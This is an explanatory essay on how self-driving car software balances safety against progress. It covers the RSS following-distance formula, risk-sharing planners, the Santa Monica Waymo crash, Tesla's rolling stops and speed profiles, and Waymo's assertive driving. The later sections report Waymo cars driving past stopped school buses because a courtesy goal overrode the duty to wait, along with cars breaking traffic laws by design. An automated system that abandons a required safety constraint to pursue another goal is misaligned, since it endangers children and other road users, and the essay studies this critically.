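In a reward function, enough progress can outweigh any amount of risk. Developers can prevent this by adding a limit that the car must respect no matter how late it is running. The best-known proposal of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

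Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formula because test driving alone can't establish that a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving. The researchers think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and demonstrating that would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

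RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but it does not promise that the car will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if another car swerves into it, and a developer could rule that out only by keeping the car off the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build the model from five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and being careful where visibility is limited.

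For the rule about not hitting anyone from behind, they imagine that the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes until it stops. The smallest safe gap, d, is the one that just avoids contact:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

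| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | 30 m/s (67 mph) |
| w | Speed of the car in front | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | The least braking it will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest braking it expects from the car in front | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the car behind covers about 15.4 metres before it starts to brake, and is then travelling at 31.5 m/s. It needs another 124 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56 metres, so the gap must be about 83 metres. If the car behind is set to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls from 124 metres to 83, and the required gap falls from 83 metres to about 42.

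So changing one assumption halves the gap without any improvement in the car's brakes. The car must instead be ready to brake harder in an emergency, which affects its passengers and whoever is following it. On a wet or icy road it may not be able to brake at 6 m/s², and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values should vary with road conditions.

Doubling the response time to one second, with b at 4 m/s², also lengthens the gap, from 83 to 111 metres. The developer has to guess B, how hard the car in front can brake. If that car can brake harder than the formula assumes, the formula no longer guarantees that the car behind can avoid hitting it. If the developer cautiously assumes that the car in front could stop instantly, the gap at the original half-second response time grows from 83 to 139 metres.

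Long gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If every car were five metres long and kept 83 metres from the next, a lane could carry about 1,200 cars an hour at this speed, compared with about 2,300 if the gaps were 42 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would also move into an 83-metre gap, and the car would have to drop back each time to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that very defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. They argue that regulators should set the formula's values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. Where no regulator has done so, the developer decides, and some companies now offer customers a choice of driving styles.

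*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a line between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving, and treats both as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Mathematics can't determine where a regulator should draw that line, but it can show what follows once the line is drawn. For example, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem-proving program to confirm that a car obeying the following-distance rule never hits the car in front, provided that both stay within the assumed limits.

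### Who bears the risk

The following-distance formula deals with two cars in a line. On an ordinary street, a car that moves away from one person often moves towards another, so the planner also has to decide how to divide the risk between them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated car and trade this off against progress. Harm to others then counts only when the car is harmed too, which is a poor measure of the risk to cyclists, because a crash can badly injure a cyclist and barely damage the car.

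*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger et al., 2022) proposes a planner that aims to distribute risk fairly among all road users, designed to fit the recommendations of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The paper also points out that any motion planner affects how risk is distributed, whether or not its developers meant it to. For instance, when Autoware's contributors set a one-metre gap beside parked vehicles, they divided risk between people who open car doors and people in the oncoming lane.

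An invented example shows what the weights do. A self-driving car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. For each of two possible paths, the planner estimates each person's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause.

| Path | Cyclist | Car's passenger | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
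| Close to the oncoming car | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

A planner that minimises total risk passes close to the cyclist, and so does one that minimises only its own passenger's risk. A planner that minimises the largest risk to any one person moves towards the oncoming car, because the largest risk there is 3, compared with 5 close to the cyclist. Doubling the weight on the cyclist's risk also moves the car away from the cyclist, because the total becomes 11 close to the cyclist and 9 towards the oncoming car. With the same road and the same risk estimates, the cyclist's risk is two and a half times as high under the first two rules as under the other two.

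Minimising total risk should produce the fewest injuries over many trips. But it can repeatedly put the danger on the same people, and cyclists don't benefit from the passenger's faster trip. Protecting the worst-off person avoids this, though it may lead to more harm overall. Giving cyclists extra weight accounts for their lack of protection, but somebody has to choose how much to add. The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car has passed, which would reduce all the risks in the table but delay the passenger. A planner will choose this only if its formula gives delay a low enough weight.

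*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of different road users and minimise the risk as it appears from each. This makes the choice between perspectives easier to examine than it would be inside a single score, but doesn't settle whose perspective should prevail.

All such planners also depend on the rest of the software. A high weight for pedestrians would not have helped Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, because Uber's software never identified her as a pedestrian.

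### Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran or walked quickly across the road between it and the large Chevrolet in front. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

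The car stopped in its lane almost at once and stayed there until a remote assistance agent in Michigan had called the emergency services and directed it to the kerb. Cruise's rules in 2023 had not included this kind of pause.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reported that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this demonstrated the system's safety benefit.

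This is plausible as a claim about braking, because software can respond faster than a person. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the human would need to start only about a quarter of a second later than the car to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. But The Robot Report pointed out that outsiders could not easily check Waymo's figure, because the company had not released a video.

The comparison also gives the human driver the same starting speed. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in automated car safety, argued that a careful human would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal regulator, wanted Waymo to publish the video to show what the girl was doing before she came out.

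The braking formula used for the Tempe crash, v² = u² − 2ad, roughly shows how much the starting speed mattered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below about 16 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped before it reached her. Waymo's hypothetical human driver, slowing from 17 to 14 mph, reduces the square by only 93. But if that driver had started at 12 mph, the impact would have been at about 7 mph or less, so a slower driver with ordinary reflexes could have done about as well as the software.

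This arithmetic is rough and uses rounded figures, and a car at a different speed would have reached the girl at a different point in her crossing. But she had come from the car's left and had nearly cleared its front when it hit her, so arriving slightly later might also have helped.

The car was not speeding when it crashed. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. A car could go from 15 to 17 mph over that distance with gentle acceleration, so it may well have obeyed both limits. A speed limit is a poor guide to the right speed beside a line of cars with children getting out of them. The RSS rule about limited visibility covers this situation. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of 0.2 seconds must be travelling at less than 10 mph to stop for a child who appears two metres ahead. A developer could reasonably require this outside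 a school at half past eight, but a car that drove this slowly beside every parked vehicle in a city would frustrate the drivers behind it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is examining this earlier choice as well as the braking. Its investigation, opened on January 28, covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (NHTSA, 2026). It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in and around school zones, and what this one did after the impact. NHTSA said the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters little for the braking, but it matters for the earlier choice, because drivers outside a school should expect children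 to get out of a queue of cars.

NHTSA then asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in them, and why it designed the system that way. The answers appear to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders don't know whether the car was going 17 mph because its software had allowed for the school or because it was still accelerating after the turn. NTSB had not determined a probable cause by early September 2026.

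The public evidence does not suggest that the car went beyond its developers' intentions. According to Axios, Waymo said the car had behaved as expected. If so, whoever chose the assumptions the software uses outside a school is responsible for the approach speed.

### Everyday judgement and trolley problems

Academic writing on the ethics of self-driving cars has concentrated on choices between victims, which the car in Santa Monica did not face. Most of these choices are versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot made famous in 1967. In this thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, found the problem in more than half of 238 academic articles on the subject. They also read 86 reports from 29 companies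 in the industry and found no direct discussion of such dilemmas, only hints of concern about extreme situations. The companies wrote those reports for investors, customers and regulators, so engineers may discuss the dilemmas even though the reports don't.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a more ordinary case. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty. The passenger will be on time only if the car maintains its speed.

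The experts, twelve from universities and six from industry, consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the law, and they also considered efficiency, comfort and whether the public would accept the car's behaviour. One said that prioritising zero risk "could result in no movement at all". Another warned that needless stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic, and one noted that waiting behind another vehicle may be safe at first but become less so as the traffic changes. One expert wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore it, but thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even above the posted limit, when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous.

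Suryana and colleagues used these answers to develop a framework that puts safety first and allows limited, justified departures from the rules. It seems sensible, but a developer could not program a car from it, because it doesn't specify how empty the opposite lane must be or how many minutes a car must spend behind a bicycle before it may cross a double line. The researchers also recruited a small sample through their own contacts and referrals, so their participants' answers are better evidence of which considerations matter than of how much weight experts in general would give them.

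Everyday cases like this deserve more attention than trolley problems, mainly because they happen all the time. A fleet may overtake cyclists thousands of times a day, so passing them slightly too closely can do more harm over a year than a bad answer to a dilemma that rarely arises. A developer's choice also applies to every car at once, whereas human drivers decide case by case. Trolley problems also assume knowledge that cars often lack, since software that misclassifies a pedestrian cannot compare the value of two lives. By the time a collision is unavoidable, an earlier decision about speed or distance has usually determined how bad it will be.

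As defenders of the trolley literature can point out, a large fleet will eventually meet even very rare situations, and developers have to program the response in advance. This raises some policy questions. Germany's ethics code for automated driving, for example, forbids distinguishing between people by personal features when an accident is unavoidable, although participants in the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey of such dilemmas, strongly preferred to spare children. But even if developers never discussed how the car should respond in an emergency, a planner that weighs the risk to each road user will produce a response, using the weights they chose for passing cyclists.

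## Driving style as a setting: Tesla's profiles and Waymo's assertive update

A developer can change how cars already on the road balance caution and progress by updating their software. Tesla and Waymo have both done this to make their cars more assertive. Tesla lets the person in the driver's seat pick a driving style from a menu, while Waymo picks one for its whole fleet. Cars from both companies have broken traffic laws, in some cases because the company decided they should.

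### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla sells its driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving, or FSD. In October 2020 it sent a small group of owners a test version that could roll through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The owner had to have the feature enabled, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every driver must stop, at less than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car needed a good enough view. The software also had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

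The 5.6 mph threshold is almost exactly 2.5 metres per second, which is probably how an engineer wrote it. A car at that speed can stop within a metre under firm braking, so the rule wasn't reckless. But it depended on the software detecting every relevant road user, and a full stop gives the sensors more time to pick up someone they have missed. The developers also had to decide what "relevant" meant, such as how close a cyclist must be to count.

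Tesla bundled rolling stops with other settings in FSD's driving profiles. FSD had three profiles at the time, Chill, Average and Assertive, and InsideEVs reported that the last two allowed rolling stops. An owner who chose Average for its medium following distance therefore also got a car that might illegally roll through a stop sign.

Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022 to discuss the feature, and on January 20 it decided to recall 53,822 cars. A software recall means a formal safety-defect filing and a change to the code, and Tesla disabled rolling stops through an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature in the fifteen months since its release.

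The filing describes a defect in 100 percent of the cars, but the software was doing what Tesla had designed it to do. Tesla had specified when the car should break the rule requiring a full stop, and at what maximum speed, so it makes no sense to attribute these rolling stops to the car's own agency.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

In October 2025 Tesla expanded the menu to five profiles. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, it added Sloth at the slow end and Mad Max at the fast end, and a more assertive profile now meant a higher maximum speed. In *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, Magid describes trying four of the five in his own Model 3. His results can be compared with the descriptions in the owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

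| Profile | Tesla's description | Magid's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Kept to the limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes few lane changes | A couple of mph over the limit |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic | 5 to 10 mph over |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often | 75 mph where the limit was 65 |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more lane changes | Did not try it |

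In Standard, Magid's car also passed a school at 30 mph during school hours, after he had made sure that no children were about. The car's screen showed the correct limit of 20 mph, so the software had the right limit and exceeded it.

The braking formula from the Tempe and Santa Monica crashes shows the effect of those 10 mph. If a car going 20 mph can just stop in front of a child, a car that brakes equally hard from the same point at 30 mph will still be going about 22 mph when it reaches the child. The impact speed would be higher still after counting the extra distance the faster car covers while the software or the driver responds.

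The same update removed the maximum speed offset, a setting in an earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* that let owners choose the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. The scroll wheel, which used to adjust the maximum speed, now switches between profiles.

Fred Lambert, who edits an electric-car news site, got a speeding ticket in Quebec in July 2026 while using FSD. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), he wrote that he had turned FSD on to show it to two friends, and that within two minutes a police officer caught the car doing 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. His video shows that FSD was active and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator, but it doesn't show that he had selected Standard, as he says he had. Lambert accepted that the ticket was his to pay, and he didn't mind the car going slightly over the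 limit when other traffic does. He complained that he could no longer cap the margin at 15 km/h, as he once would have.

Tesla removed the maximum-speed control on principle. Magid quotes Tesla software engineer Phil Duan, who called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control" and wrote that FSD treats almost all user inputs as errors. In his view, the user should give a destination and a style, and the car should choose the right speed. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern", an engineering term for a common but harmful design. He said Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*.

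### What the owner chooses

Tesla's default profile is Sloth, so a driver whose car speeds has usually chosen a faster one, such as Hurry, at some point. The driver can also brake or switch profiles at any time. NHTSA contacted Tesla about the Mad Max profile in the month of its release. The agency also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). Tesla likewise tells owners in its manual that they are driving at all times.

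But the owner chooses only among five labels. Tesla decided how fast each profile drives and how far the scale extends. It also bundled speed with lane changing, so a driver who picks a profile to keep up with traffic must also accept how readily that profile changes lanes. Three of the four profiles that Magid tried exceeded the speed limit. A person who selects "Mad Max" can expect aggressive driving, but "Standard" sounds like a recommendation, and Magid thought it should mean driving at the speed limit.

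Besides the profile, Tesla lists the posted limit, navigation data, the speed of surrounding vehicles and historical data from other Teslas as inputs to the car's speed. The car's speed on a given street may therefore partly reflect how other owners have driven there. Now that trained networks do most of the driving, "Standard" may not correspond to a single number that an owner could look up, and a later update could change what the label means without the owner changing the setting.

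The available profiles also vary by country. The Driven found that when Tesla released the new version in Australia in June 2026, owners got every profile except Mad Max.

Elluswamy's plan would give the owner even less explicit choice. If the software infers a preferred speed from how the owner drives, they may get a speeding ticket for a preference they never stated. They could still brake, but it would be hard to say they had chosen the speed.

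Pedestrians have no say in how these cars are set to drive. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the evidence consists of three social-media videos and four incidents, with no crashes, and that the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to open a full investigation. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, including some Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals (Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*, 2026). If the allegation is true of these cars, Tesla can't attribute the speeding to an owner's choice of profile.

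### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA had opened a larger investigation on October 7, 2025, shortly before Mad Max came out. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The agency had counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

Most of the reports described one of two situations. In the first, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. Six of these cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured somebody. In the second, the car moved into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. In a smaller group of reports, the car went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight on.

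None of this looks like a driving style, since Tesla has never offered a profile that runs red lights and NHTSA was not investigating speed. It is less clear whether the cars misread the signals or read them correctly and went anyway. At least some apparently stopped at the red light and then drove off. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese round-up of Tesla's regulatory troubles, says investigators concluded from this that the fault probably lay in the software's decisions and not in its cameras. NHTSA's document is more cautious and says some drivers complained that the car had failed to detect or display the correct signal. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a fix. A problem that recurs at one junction may have more to do with the layout of its lights than with a general tendency to run red lights.

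NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible for what a Level 2 car does, but it is asking whether the driver gets a fair chance to exercise that responsibility. A person supervising a car that has stopped at a red light has little reason to expect it to set off, and the car may be in the junction before they can brake. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which NHTSA sent to Tesla that December, asked for a timeline of each crash starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports, and had added railway crossings to its concerns.

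Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. According to Sina, Tesla said it had to review about 8,313 records by hand and got an extension to February 23. In early September 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and had not led to a recall. A different FSD investigation moved up a stage in March. Electrek reported that it concerns crashes in poor visibility.

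### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo's passengers can't choose a driving style. For years its cars were known for yielding to other drivers at stop signs and letting in anyone who wanted to merge. By autumn 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed a change. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, collected their accounts for the Wall Street Journal and asked the company about them.

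Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, confirmed that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown. Her car had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture from it.

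Ludwick's main example was a stopped delivery truck that a car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line or obstruct traffic. He said a human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too. Autoware's developers put the same decision into a single setting.

The other conduct in Bindley's article is harder to attribute, because Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking.

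| Conduct | Who reported it | Waymo's position |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Waymo | Intended |
| Accelerating as soon as a pedestrian had cleared the front of the car | The pedestrian | Confirmed the general aim of assertiveness, not this act |
| Two Waymos changing lanes at the same moment in a tunnel | A driver behind them | No comment |
| Setting off at a four-way stop alongside another car, out of turn, then changing lanes without signalling | Bindley | No comment |
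| Rolling through a stop | A resident, who had heard it from a friend | Designs its cars to make a full stop |
| Making an illegal U-turn in San Bruno | Two police officers | Apologised and promised to look into it |

The U-turn is the best documented of these. One night in September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, were talking about how Waymo's cars had begun to drive more like people when a Waymo across the junction made a U-turn in front of a sign prohibiting it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through a speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time gave them no way to cite a driverless car.

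The car may have made the turn because the sign was missing from Waymo's map and the car's cameras overlooked it. Its designers would have approved of the same turn at an ordinary junction. Or the software may have represented the ban but let a shorter route outweigh it. That would be unintended goal-directed conduct if the designers had meant the ban to be absolute, but their responsibility if they had knowingly allowed the software to override it. Waymo has not published an explanation, and the apology is consistent with all of these possibilities.

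The rolling stop raises the same difficulty on weaker evidence. To a bystander, a Waymo creeping through a junction at 3 mph would look just like a 2021 Tesla in its Average profile. But Tesla programmed its cars to do this, while Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. If the resident's friend was right, the Waymo is the better candidate for conduct that nobody chose. It could have kept rolling to make progress in a way its designers reject, or it could have misjudged where the stop line was, and one second-hand anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

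### Should a car be assertive?

Much of the case for assertiveness doesn't involve breaking any law. A car that takes its turn promptly at a four-way stop is easier for everybody to deal with than one that hesitates, starts and stops again. Braking for no visible reason may also cause rear-end collisions, because the driver behind doesn't expect it. In most of the crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars before the Tempe crash, another driver hit them from behind, though it is unclear how often needless braking was the cause. Waiting indefinitely behind a truck is also risky, because impatient drivers will try to get round both vehicles.

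Ludwick's argument about conflicting rules is a good one in the case of the truck, because it seems reasonable for a car to cross the line slowly, with a clear view of an empty lane, when the alternative is to block the street. But it doesn't justify much of the other conduct. No rule required the car in San Bruno to turn round where it did, since it could presumably have gone on to another junction, and a car can signal before a lane change without obstructing anyone.

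The objection to lawbreaking by design is mostly about scale. Cossette Drossler, the San Francisco resident who told Bindley about the rolling stop, admits to making rolling stops herself, but only when she thinks it is safe. She was less sure that a Waymo could judge the risk. A mistake of hers affects one junction, but a developer's rule runs in every car. Suppose each of the 53,822 Teslas in the 2022 recall had reached ten suitable junctions a day. The rule would have operated about half a million times daily, so overlooking a pedestrian once in a million times would mean a miss about every two days. A supervising driver might catch the error, but a Waymo doesn't have one.

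Other people also rely on the law to predict what a car will do. The pedestrian in Bindley's table was already past the car when it accelerated, and he was unhurt but caught off guard. If cars routinely leave that little margin, people who walk slowly or change direction lose some of the protection a crosswalk is supposed to give.

Uniformity also makes a bad rule easier to remove. One update ended Tesla's rolling stops, whereas no regulator has ended them among human drivers. Tesla decided to remove the feature ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA about it, so it might have done so much earlier if it had been required to disclose the seven conditions before release. That would be a sensible requirement for any rule about when a car may break the law. Waymo's policy on double yellow lines is public only in outline, through a newspaper interview, so outsiders don't know how far ahead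 the car must be able to see or how long it waits before crossing.

### Waymo's crash figures

If assertive driving had made Waymo's cars much more dangerous, their crash record should show it. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, at the average human crash rate. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

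On this measure, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. In its September 2026 update, Waymo also reported 82 percent (841) fewer crashes with any injury.

The serious-injury figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies about 58 for human drivers and about three for its own cars. With a count that small, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85 and 99 percent because of chance alone. Chance affects the airbag figure less, since it implies about 78 crashes against an expected 435.

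Waymo's earlier totals allow a rough comparison over time. EVMagz reported the totals through June 2025, before the accounts Bindley collected. Later totals come from Waymo's update at 170 million miles and from Waymo (2026).

| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 79% |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% | 83% |
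| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 82% |

Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so a recent deterioration would be partly hidden. But the last year can be separated out. If the reduction in airbag crashes was 79 percent over the first 96 million miles and 82 percent over all 271 million, it must have been about 84 percent over the 175 million miles in between, assuming that the human benchmark stayed roughly the same:

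(271 × 0.82 − 96 × 0.79) ÷ 175 ≈ 0.84

So Waymo's record doesn't seem to have worsened as its cars became more assertive. This counts against the fear that assertive driving would lead to many more serious crashes. It is weaker evidence that assertiveness made the cars safer, because Waymo changed its software gradually through regular updates and was improving other things at the same time. Phoenix's share of the miles also fell from 48 to 34 percent. The totals don't separate out rear-end collisions, which are often too minor to set off an airbag, so they don't show whether hesitation used to cause such collisions.

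Waymo produced all these numbers itself. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68 percent lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was more sceptical, noting that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. Still, two quite different analyses both found a large advantage for Waymo.

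The benchmark is also fairly easy to beat in some respects. The average human crash rate includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) noted another limit, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Crash rates also leave out illegal turns that don't cause a crash, so Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers overall and still be safer if they never made U-turns where a sign forbids them.

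Tesla's public figures provide no comparable test of its profiles. Sina reports the company's claim of one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, and critics' reply that many of those miles are on easy roads such as motorways. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. Even a sound average for all FSD driving would combine owners who use Sloth with owners who use Mad Max, so it could not show how much risk the faster profile adds.

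## Waymo cars and stopped school buses

Crash rates also leave out cars that drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped when they approach a stopped school bus showing flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. These signals protect children who are about to cross the road and may be hidden by the bus.

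By late January 2026, school officials in Austin and Atlanta had counted more than 30 violations by Waymo cars involving stopped school buses. Waymo blamed a feature it had designed to keep its cars out of other vehicles' way. Its explanation makes this the clearest documented case of a self-driving car pursuing a goal its designers gave it in a way they rejected, though the feature probably can't explain all the violations.

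### Atlanta, September 2025

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car first stopped, then turned briefly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away down its left side. The car passed the crossing control arm, a bar that makes children walk well clear of the front bumper, while students were getting off nearby. It also passed the stop arm.

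NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. It had only one incident on file, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others.

The car steered round the corner of the bus, so its software had detected a large object there. The manoeuvre doesn't show whether the software had recognised the object as a school bus, or whether it had detected the lights and the stop arm.

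### A courtesy feature and a new predictor

Waymo explained the behaviour that December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. This is reasonable, since a stationary robotaxi can trap a bus that needs to pull out or turn.

These courtesy features had been in the software for some time. On August 20, 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how the predictor estimated what other road users intended to do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. An encounter with a school bus could then go as follows:

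1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software concluded from the new predictions that it might be impeding the bus or some other priority vehicle.
3. The courtesy feature called for the car to move so that it would no longer be in the way.
4. The car drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm.

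By Waymo's account, the behaviour needed both the courtesy feature and the new predictor.

| | Old predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| With the courtesy feature | The car stays stopped | The car sometimes concludes that it is in the way and drives on |
| Without the courtesy feature | The car stays stopped (inferred) | The car may still conclude that it is in the way, but has no reason to act on it (inferred) |

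Waymo's report covers only the top row. The bottom row follows from Waymo's explanation, but the company has not described a test with the feature removed.

This can happen without anyone changing the rules about buses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner assigns a penalty of 60 to passing a stopped school bus and a penalty of 100 to holding up a priority vehicle, and multiplies the second by the probability that the car is in the way. If the old predictor puts that probability at 10 percent, the penalty for waiting is 10, so the car waits. If the new one puts it at 70 percent, the penalty for waiting is 70, which is more than 60, so the car passes the bus.

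Whoever chose 60 and 100 in effect decided that the car should pass a school bus whenever the probability exceeded 60 percent. This never mattered with the old predictor. Waymo hasn't said whether its planner compares costs like this, and some or all of the trade-off could be inside a trained network. But Waymo's description of the remedy implies that the earlier software made some such trade-off. In the updated software, the car "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying put for a school bus with active signals.

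Waymo could instead have corrected only the predictor, bringing the 70 percent back down to 10, but a later change to the predictor could then have exposed the same trade-off. Giving priority to staying stopped is the better repair, provided that the software recognises the bus and its signals. The car should then wait even if the software calculates that it is certainly in the way.

### Why this counts as unintended goal-directed conduct

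In the Cruise crash, the designers would have approved of the manoeuvre if the software's picture of the situation had been accurate. In the school bus case, the software was probably also wrong to conclude that the car was impeding the bus, since a bus letting children off isn't usually waiting for anyone to move. But even if the bus driver had needed the space, the law would have required the car to wait, and so do the priorities in Waymo's own remedy.

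In the behaviour Waymo describes, the car had detected the bus and was already yielding to it, which was the correct response. The software then stopped yielding in favour of another goal.

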